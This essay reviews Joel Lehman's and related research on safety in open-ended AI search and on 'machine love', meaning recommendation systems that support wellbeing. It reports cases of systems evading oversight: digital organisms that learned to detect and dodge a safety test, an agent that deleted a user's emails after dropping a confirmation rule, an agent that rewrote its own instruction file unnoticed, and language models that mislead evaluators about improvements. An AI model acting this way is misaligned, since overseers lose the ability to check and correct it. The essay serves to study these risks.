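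Greater intelligence would not necessarily help. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that the orthogonality thesis has fairly strong philosophical support. The thesis holds that an agent of any level of ability could pursue almost any goal. A very capable machine built to make paperclips could understand that its goal was trivial and still pursue it. They note that if there are objective moral facts for reason to discover, as moral realism holds, agents might be more likely to reach the same moral judgements as humans. But philosophers dispute moral realism, and an agent that recognised a moral fact would still have to care about it to act on it.

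The argument does show that keeping agents faithful to their explicit incentives isn't always safe. An AI that pursued only its own survival and reproduction would be dangerous because it was faithful to those incentives. In an open-ended search with such incentives, a good outcome probably requires agents to depart from them somewhat, though that alone is far from enough.

### Evidence on steering

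Designers who cannot rely on a lucky departure need some way to steer. Ecoffet and colleagues look for evidence in attempts to redirect biological evolution. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in only 30 generations. But cane toads, which people released in Australia to solve a problem, did great ecological damage without solving it, and "killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production.

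The fox breeders kept animals that evolution had already produced in controlled conditions and chose which could reproduce. In effect, they added a directed search to the end of an open-ended one. The toads, by contrast, entered a working ecosystem, where other species could respond to them. The fox case therefore offers some hope of reshaping an agent after taking it out of an open-ended system, but the toad case is a better guide to the risks of intervening in the system while it runs.

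Selection can also go wrong when it is based on only part of an organism's behaviour. In an anecdote that Lehman and colleagues collected in 2018, Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms that copied themselves inside a computer, without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant separately and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. After a while, copying rates began to rise anyway. The organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and to stop copying when those inputs appeared.

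Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, but the organisms got around this by using randomness. An organism that performed a speed-boosting task only half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could still benefit from the task later. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing organisms as soon as they outpaced their ancestors. This case is closer to open-ended search than those of Sims and GenProg, because the organisms competed simply by reproducing. The safety test became another selection pressure, which favored organisms that could evade it.

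Ecoffet and colleagues propose several experiments to learn, while the stakes are low, how far open-ended search can be steered. In one, researchers would run a search for a while, copy it and let the copies continue separately with different random numbers. If the copies produced similar agents, the outcome would be at least partly predictable. Researchers could then vary the selection pressures and the environment to see which changes reliably altered the result.

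Such a study could reveal broad tendencies, but it would be much weaker evidence that dangerous outcomes are rare. If researchers made 20 copies and each had a 14% chance of producing a dangerous agent, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that none did (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Researchers would need many more copies to rule out a risk of 1%, and each copy might require an enormous amount of computation.

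Another experiment would test whether a search can find what its designers want without ever producing what they don't. Researchers would give MAP-Elites, the search algorithm that evolved the Sodarace robots, lists of wanted and unwanted niches. It would have to find high-scoring candidates for the wanted niches without ever producing one for an unwanted niche. In a simpler version, novelty search would have to discover as many ways of driving a robot as possible without trying one that hits a wall.

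This is a good test because it makes the conflict between safety and creativity measurable. The route to a solution may be roundabout, as in the deceptive maze. If the only route to a wanted niche leads through an unwanted one, a program that avoids unwanted niches will never reach it. However, the researchers would have to list the wanted and unwanted niches in advance, and one worry about open-ended systems is that they will produce something nobody thought to list.

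Ecoffet and colleagues say they offer "few confident recommendations". They think existing evidence does not settle whether anyone can resolve the tension between creativity and control.

### Growing values instead of writing them

In 2017 Stanley and colleagues had been more hopeful. They pointed out that AI safety researchers were trying to express human values in a mathematical objective, which is extremely difficult. They suggested it might be easier to work out what kind of environment encourages such values to evolve, and then build an artificial world where "gentle cooperation naturally flourishes". Human values had, after all, come from an open-ended process.

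Clune drew nearly the opposite lesson two years later. Natural evolution is fiercely competitive, and a researcher who copied it might get an AI inclined to violence, jealousy or deception because those traits had helped its ancestors win. This could happen by accident if the researcher didn't notice what the simulated world was rewarding. Someone could also decide to accept the risk because competition was the fastest way to general AI, or because people believed it was.

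Human history supports both views, since people are capable of great kindness and great cruelty. The disagreement is about whether a designer could get the kindness without the cruelty. Even a cooperative world would not be enough, because its agents would learn to cooperate with those they had to live with, and humans might not be among them. Ants, for example, work closely with their nestmates and fight ants from other colonies. A designer would therefore have to make the agents care about humans too, and deciding exactly what that means brings back much of the specification problem.

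Clune also worried that researchers working on an AI-GA might combine the right ingredients with enough computing power and set off a runaway open-ended process that led to intelligence beyond their own. They might not realise this until afterwards, because the same amount of computation might previously have achieved very little. Clune thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress beforehand, but he did not rule out a sudden jump.

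None of the systems described so far has shown anything like such a jump. The original POET eventually ran out of new challenges, and the Darwin Gödel Machine depended on tasks that people supplied. This is only mildly reassuring, because Clune is worried about a combination of ingredients that nobody has found yet.

If such a system succeeded, people might struggle to understand it. An open-ended search could invent new kinds of neural network, but current methods for examining networks are often made for particular designs and need a lot of manual work. Clune expects an AI-GA to be harder to understand than a machine people built piece by piece, though he adds that ordinary networks are already so opaque that the difference may not matter.

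Clune published the AI-GA proposal even though he considered this research more dangerous than the manual approach. He reasoned that if AI-GAs are the fastest path to general AI, somebody will pursue them anyway, so society is better off knowing about the risks early. People he respected disagreed. His argument assumes that AI-GAs would attract researchers even without publicity, and he was highly uncertain that they would be the fastest path.

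### A difference of kind or of degree

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the paper by Ecoffet and colleagues in issue 115 of the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2020. Shah welcomed the work but expected safety research on open-ended search to look much like safety research on neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. He thought open-ended search would make the problems harder without adding new kinds of problem. He was keen on studying how environments shape agents, such as what would make them cautious, because it would help with either approach.

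Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a reason to think that prediction, at least, is a special difficulty. They define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system's products and tries to predict the next ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the product at time T after watching until time t. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

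- **Novelty.** However far ahead the observer looks, there is always a later product that is harder to predict. For every T after t there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], where E means the average over chance.
- **Learnability.** Watching for longer helps. If t′ falls between t and T, then E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns that it is random and then has nothing more to learn. One that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

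This definition makes unpredictability part of open-endedness, so a designer can't remove it and still have an open-ended system. It also requires people to be able to learn from what the system makes. Hughes and colleagues conclude that any system worth building must help its human observers keep understanding what it makes, both for safety and because people can't use discoveries they don't understand. But learnability requires only that the observer's error fall, and it can fall while remaining large. People could therefore learn something from every product and still understand too little to recognise a dangerous one.

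An unpredictable system is not always unsafe. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended during its training, because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. Anyone could predict that it would only play Go, even though nobody could predict all its moves. A system's danger depends on what it can affect as well as on how surprising it is. AlphaGo also had a clear objective, to win, which suggests that a system with a stated objective can still produce open-ended results.

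Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, disagree with Shah and argue that the risks differ in kind. Their main reason is that an open-ended system keeps changing, so a test result can go out of date, whereas developers usually train and test a model and then release something that stays roughly the same. In the paper's notation, an observer at time t estimates the risk of a product A as Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ], where h is the harm it does and Mₜ is what the observer knows by then. Even if A meets the limit, Rₜ(A) ≤ ε, later products may not.

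Their examples come from OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's behalf. In one incident, a user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting. The software discarded this instruction when the agent's working memory filled up, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. This failure has little to do with open-endedness, since the agent was long-running but its task was ordinary. In a more relevant report, an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the resulting change for two weeks.

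Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that many current systems fall between fixed models and fully open-ended ones, and that partly adaptive systems can have milder versions of the same problems. This suggests there is no sharp divide between the two kinds, but it makes the problems more urgent, because people already use partly adaptive systems. Among other things, they suggest lightweight monitors that check everything a system produces and pass doubtful cases to more careful supervisors, and a "complexity budget" that keeps products from becoming too complicated for people to evaluate. Both are research proposals, and a strict budget would also limit what the system could discover.

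The contrast with directed search has also weakened. Directed search still gives the designer a closer connection to the product, but that connection is no longer as simple as Ecoffet and colleagues described. Sheth and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models can learn to convince human evaluators that their work has improved when it has not. This is the same kind of failure as GenProg's empty list, except that the model exploits a person's judgement. A language model's explicit incentives are also fairly indirect, because text prediction and people's approval are only stand-ins for the helpful and safe system that developers want.

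So Shah seems right that specification problems and agents with unintended goals arise in both approaches. The point Sheth and colleagues add matters most when a search continues after people have started using its products. A developer can take a walker out of POET, stop its training and test it like any other network. If the agents keep evolving while in use, the developer can test only those that exist so far.

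## From safe behaviour to human wellbeing

Lehman's solo paper *Machine Love* (2023) is about how a recommendation system can work exactly as designed and still leave its users worse off. It deals mainly with systems already in wide use, such as social media feeds and video recommendations, and has little to do with how to reach general AI.

Most of these systems rely on revealed preferences, the assumption that what people choose shows what they really want. If someone watches another video, the system takes this as evidence that the video was good for them. Taken strictly, the assumption rules out addiction, because it implies that nobody chooses against their own interests. It also gives companies a reason to maximise engagement, the time people spend on a product. Lehman argues that maximising engagement favours behaviour people can keep up for hours, which tends to be familiar, comfortable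 or addictive. This puts personal growth at a disadvantage, because growth is often uncomfortable.

Lehman uses "machine love" to mean machine action that supports people's own growth, without claiming that the machine feels anything. A social network that worked this way would help lonely users meet one another instead of offering them an artificial companion.

In the January 2025 interview, Filan objected that people also want to understand the world and have meaningful relationships. Lehman agreed, but compared recent decades to "death by 1,000 paper cuts", in which people keep gaining a little convenience at the expense of something else. On this account, people want both another ten minutes of scrolling and the life they would choose on reflection, and the two conflict. This version of the argument is easier to defend because no expert has to decide what is good for everyone, though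 it still requires some way of finding out what people would choose on reflection.

### A small world of needs

Lehman built a simulation to show how engagement and wellbeing can diverge. It uses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which has five levels: physical needs such as food and shelter, safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation, or realising one's potential. In Maslow's theory, people turn to the higher needs once they have met the lower ones. Lehman claims only that the theory is a richer picture of people than revealed preferences, not that it is literally true.

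In "Maslow's Gridworld", a single agent moves around a board of 8 × 8 squares, some of which serve a need. It follows fixed rules:

1. Each need has a level between 0 and 100, which falls by 1 at every time step.
2. The agent attends to its lowest unmet need. If it remembers any squares that serve this need, it goes to the one with the highest salience, meaning the one that looks most attractive. Otherwise it explores.
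3. While the agent is on the square, the need rises by 7 times the square's replenishment rate, which measures how well the square really meets the need. The agent stays until the need is full or a lower one runs out.

In the supportive version of the world, more attractive squares work better. The adversarial version adds belonging squares that look more attractive than the ordinary ones but work less well. These added squares represent products designed to hold people's attention.

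An ordinary belonging square has a replenishment rate of 1. The agent's need for belonging rises by 7 and falls by 1 at each step there, so it fills from empty in about 17 steps. At an adversarial square with a rate of 0.25, the net gain is 0.75 per step, and filling the need would take about 133 steps. Physical needs go from full to empty in 100 steps, so the agent has to leave before its need for belonging is full. It rarely satisfies that need and has less time for esteem and self-actualisation.

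Lehman measured flourishing as the average number of needs the agent met. Over 40 runs, average flourishing was significantly lower in the adversarial world (p < 1e-5, meaning chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in 100,000 comparisons), while engagement was higher. The worse the adversarial squares worked, the less the agent flourished.

Lehman then started from the supportive world and let an evolutionary algorithm change the squares. When it rewarded flourishing, it produced belonging squares that were attractive and worked well, and engagement rose as a by-product. When it rewarded engagement, both engagement and flourishing rose at first. Then the algorithm produced many attractive belonging squares that barely worked, because these kept the agent busy for longest, and flourishing fell. It also supplied plenty of squares for the lower needs, so the agent could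 eat quickly and return to the belonging squares. A designer who checked only the early part of the run would have concluded that engagement was a good measure of wellbeing.

Lehman says that "the results are intuitive, given the assumptions", and they depend heavily on one assumption, that the agent remembers how attractive a square was but not how well it worked. The agent therefore can't learn to avoid a square that keeps disappointing it, whereas people sometimes delete an app that disappoints them. The simulation explains how maximising engagement could harm people who don't learn from disappointment, but it can't show how common that is.

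### Fromm's principles in a language model

Lehman could read the agent's flourishing directly from the program. Nobody has such a reading for a real person, and psychologists and philosophers disagree about what flourishing is. For guidance he turned to the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, whose book *The Art of Loving* (1956) treats love as a skill that people can learn. Fromm gave it four parts:

- Care is an active concern for someone's life and growth. Algorithms put great effort into engagement but very little into this.
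- Responsibility means being able and ready to respond. Many apps give users no way to say that they regretted the last hour.
- Respect means wanting someone to grow in their own way and for their own sake. It keeps care from turning into control.
- Knowledge is an understanding that goes below the surface, such as seeing that an angry person is really anxious or lonely.

Lehman tested whether a language model could put these principles into practice, mostly using davinci-003, an OpenAI model from late 2022. To test care, he used a program that turned the agent's movements into a diary. In the adversarial world, a typical diary repeated 75 minutes of work, 280 minutes of social media and a 75-minute meal. The model summarised the diary and then answered, as a trusted friend would, whether this person was growing towards their best life. It gave the right answer in all 15 runs from each world.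 When Lehman optimised the world to make the model answer "yes", the agent met 3.60 needs on average, compared with 2.38 when he optimised for engagement.

The diaries made this test easy by describing the good belonging squares as meeting friends and the bad ones as browsing social media. The model only had to reproduce a common opinion of social media. The probability it gave to "yes" was also a crude target, because it soon rose above 0.999 and could then barely distinguish a good world from a better one.

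Some people do well on social media, and a system that relied on the model's general assessment would misjudge them. Lehman therefore simulated two kinds of user who spent equally long online, one who found social media addictive and one who had found a supportive community there. To add responsibility and respect, he let the system ask users about their experience, with a language model playing the user. The system then consistently told the two kinds apart (p < 0.0001), whereas the version without questions wrongly classified the second kind as not flourishing.

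Asking users is clearly better than guessing from screen time, but these simulated users were unusually easy to interview. Lehman's prompt described the first kind as "easily addicted to social media" and prone to feeling inadequate there. The simulated user said as much, and the system summarised the answer. Real people may not realise they have a problem or want to admit it. Lehman stresses how often people misunderstand what would fulfil them.

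The test of knowledge used attachment theory, which describes how people handle closeness. Secure people are comfortable with it, anxious people fear abandonment, and avoidant people keep their distance. A language model wrote five-entry diaries about imaginary relationships, and the system had to infer both partners' styles. Lehman blocked words such as "anxious" and "avoid" so that the system could not just look for them. Across ten simulations of each pairing of styles, the system was right 87% of the time. Once it had at least four entries, it was right 97% of the time, and it made no mistakes in the answers where it was also at least 95% confident.

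Those figures cover secure-secure and anxious-avoidant pairs. The system usually mislabelled anxious or avoidant people as secure when their partners were secure. The diaries for these mixed pairs contained only subtle signs of insecurity. The signs were obvious in the anxious-avoidant pairs because Lehman had told the model to have the avoidant partner mock the other at one stage.

In a last experiment, he put a relationship app based on this system into the gridworld. Users with the app stopped choosing unsuitable partners sooner than those without it, who eventually caught up. However, the program raised a user's self-awareness whenever the app made a correct inference, and higher self-awareness automatically made unsuitable partners less attractive. He had therefore built in the assumption that telling people about their attachment style helps them.

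Today's models are far more capable than davinci-003, so its trouble with subtle cases is a poor guide to what they could do. A better model would not make up for the lack of real users, and Lehman calls tests with people an important next step.

### Paternalism and pretended affection

A system that acts on a theory of what is good for people might overrule them. To address this risk, Lehman relies mainly on Fromm's principle of respect. The system should keep checking whether it is having the effect the user wants, and users should be able to opt out or, ideally, replace its model with another.

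Checking works well when someone dislikes their own habits. It helps less when a user says, after thinking about it, that they want the addictive feed. If the system provides it, it is back to giving people what they ask for, and if it refuses, it is paternalistic. Lehman's emphasis on autonomy suggests that it should provide the feed, in which case machine love protects people from their impulses but not from mistakes they make after careful thought.

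Lehman also opposes one version of machine love for everybody. He would like many versions, suited to different cultures and tested on a small scale. A single system could also contain several conceptions of love, favour actions that fit all of them and avoid any that would be deeply harmful under even one. He compares this to acting under moral uncertainty, when an agent doesn't know which ethical theory is right. He and Adrien Ecoffet had worked on that problem in *Reinforcement Learning under Moral Uncertainty*, released in 2020 and published in 2021. That paper was a step towards the later work, because in it they looked for a way to act well without first settling on a single account of what is good.

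This would probably prevent some serious errors, but it rules out any action that is unacceptable under even one conception. Leaving a strict religious community might count as growth under one conception and as a grave harm under another. The system would then have to stay out of the matter, even if the user had asked for help. Somebody also has to decide which conceptions to include.

Another objection is that machine love would mean machines pretending to love people. Lehman wants machines to avoid this, and would prefer that they neither simulate emotion nor encourage people to bond with them. In a July 2023 podcast, *AI creativity and love (with Joel Lehman)* (Greenberg, 2023), the host asked whether it matters that language models can only act as if they care. Lehman answered that it matters a great deal in the long term, because people need to be confident that more powerful systems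 will do what people want. He was less concerned about a recommendation system that helps people find affection elsewhere.

Lehman thought AI companions might help people who are really struggling, but he worried about a companion that turned a little cold towards users who didn't pay for the premium version, and told Greenberg, "It just creeps me out."

Lehman's own test system did not meet his standard. It told one simulated user "I'm sorry to hear that" and another that it was glad they were enjoying themselves. Lehman admits that it feigned emotion and leaves the problem to future work. His instructions asked only for a respectful and polite interviewer, so it seems that a language model can imitate sympathy without being asked to. A system that only chooses which videos to show has less opportunity to do this, but it is also less able to ask people how they are.

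Manipulation may be the more serious danger. An app that knows a user fears abandonment could help them choose a kinder partner, or use that fear to keep them subscribed. Lehman acknowledges the risk but argues that companies already optimize against human psychology, so the world needs examples of the same knowledge put to good use. That is a good reason to do the research, but a company could still adopt the techniques without respecting its users.

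### What changed and when

The dates suggest that Lehman added wellbeing to his earlier interests rather than moving away from safety. Safety came up in 2017 in a remark about environments in which human values might evolve, and it was the main subject of his papers in 2019 and 2020. When Imbue interviewed him in 2021, he was working on open-endedness, reinforcement learning and AI safety at OpenAI. His 2022 work on evolving programs was about open-ended search.

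Wellbeing became Lehman's main subject with *Machine Love* in 2023. He and Amanda Ngo, a coach who had previously worked on trustworthy language models, also wrote about it in *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay published in The Gradient in about 2024. Lehman returned to open-endedness in the 2025 paper on Knightian uncertainty, which also made recommendations for safety.

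When Greenberg asked Lehman what drew him to combinations such as love and AI, he said that he had been looking for a way "to holistically approach life" and that his research reflected a hunger for a worldview. He was also drawn to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, for its "merger of the head and the heart". Concern about how machine learning affects people at scale prompted *Machine Love*, but he did not present it as a break with his earlier work. In the same conversation he said that breakthroughs in open-endedness would not surprise him, and that the tension between creativity and control might be "unresolvable".

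### Measures that stand in for what matters

Distrust of fixed measures is common to all of this work. In the deceptive maze, a robot that got closer to the goal could end up in a dead end. In the gridworld, rising engagement was a good sign until the algorithm learned to produce it in ways that left the agent worse off. Lehman cites *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* when he warns against optimizing a stand-in for wellbeing.

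In a maze, the measure of progress misleads, but everyone can agree on whether a robot has reached the end. With wellbeing, people also disagree about the goal. Novelty search could ignore progress because the program could test whether a robot had reached the end, but an app developer has no such test for a good life.

The essay in The Gradient therefore keeps measures and tries to make them less dangerous. Lehman and Ngo propose using many of them, adapting them to different cultures and revising them when they fail, an approach they call "metric federalism". They would measure AI at four stages, and they use autonomy as an example:

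- **Capabilities.** Can the model work out how skilled a person is at a task?
- **Behaviour.** Does the system ask guiding questions instead of simply giving the answer?
- **Usage.** Do people use it for help with tasks they find meaningful, or to avoid doing them?
- **Impact.** Do surveys find that people feel more able to pursue their own goals?

Measuring at several stages has an advantage over a single score, because a system that scored well at the first three stages but left people feeling less capable would show that something was wrong with the earlier measures. Lehman and Ngo say that measures should not become direct targets for optimization, but they also hope that benchmarks will push AI companies to compete on wellbeing. Companies that compete on a benchmark will train their models to do well on it. Several measures are harder to game than one, unless they all miss the same problems,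 as they might if they all depend on what people say about themselves.

Lehman ran into this problem in a project he described to Filan in 2025. He wanted to recommend books that people would still be grateful for years later, and he had data from Goodreads, a site where readers review books. He counted how often reviewers said a book had changed their life, which sounds more meaningful than a star rating, and self-help authors such as Tony Robbins ranked highest. He said the books may really have changed some readers' lives, but other readers may only have felt the excitement of a new idea.

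Even a real change might be for the worse, and it is unclear who should judge. A reader may approve of their new outlook because the book has changed their standards, even though their earlier self would have been appalled. Lehman suggested that a system could describe how a book might affect someone and let them decide, or help a person who hoped to appreciate *Ulysses* one day. He thought there were probably principled ways to handle such cases, but did not claim to have found them.

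Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since taken up similar questions. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), they argue that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Lehman is not part of the group, but they cite *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which he co-wrote, as a proposal to align institutions together with AI.

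They draw directly on *Machine Love*, as one source among many, when they discuss how to measure human growth. They suggest, for example, judging an assistant by whether it helps someone complete a task while building the skills to do it alone next time. They also want long-term studies of users, since current tests of flourishing mostly consist of single questions and answers.

Because such studies are slow, Laukkonen and colleagues also propose short-term signs, such as whether people immediately feel more autonomous, competent and connected to others. These are probably better measures of wellbeing than time spent on a website. But an assistant could learn to make people feel competent without teaching them anything, so developers would still need the slow studies to check whether the short-term signs still tracked wellbeing.
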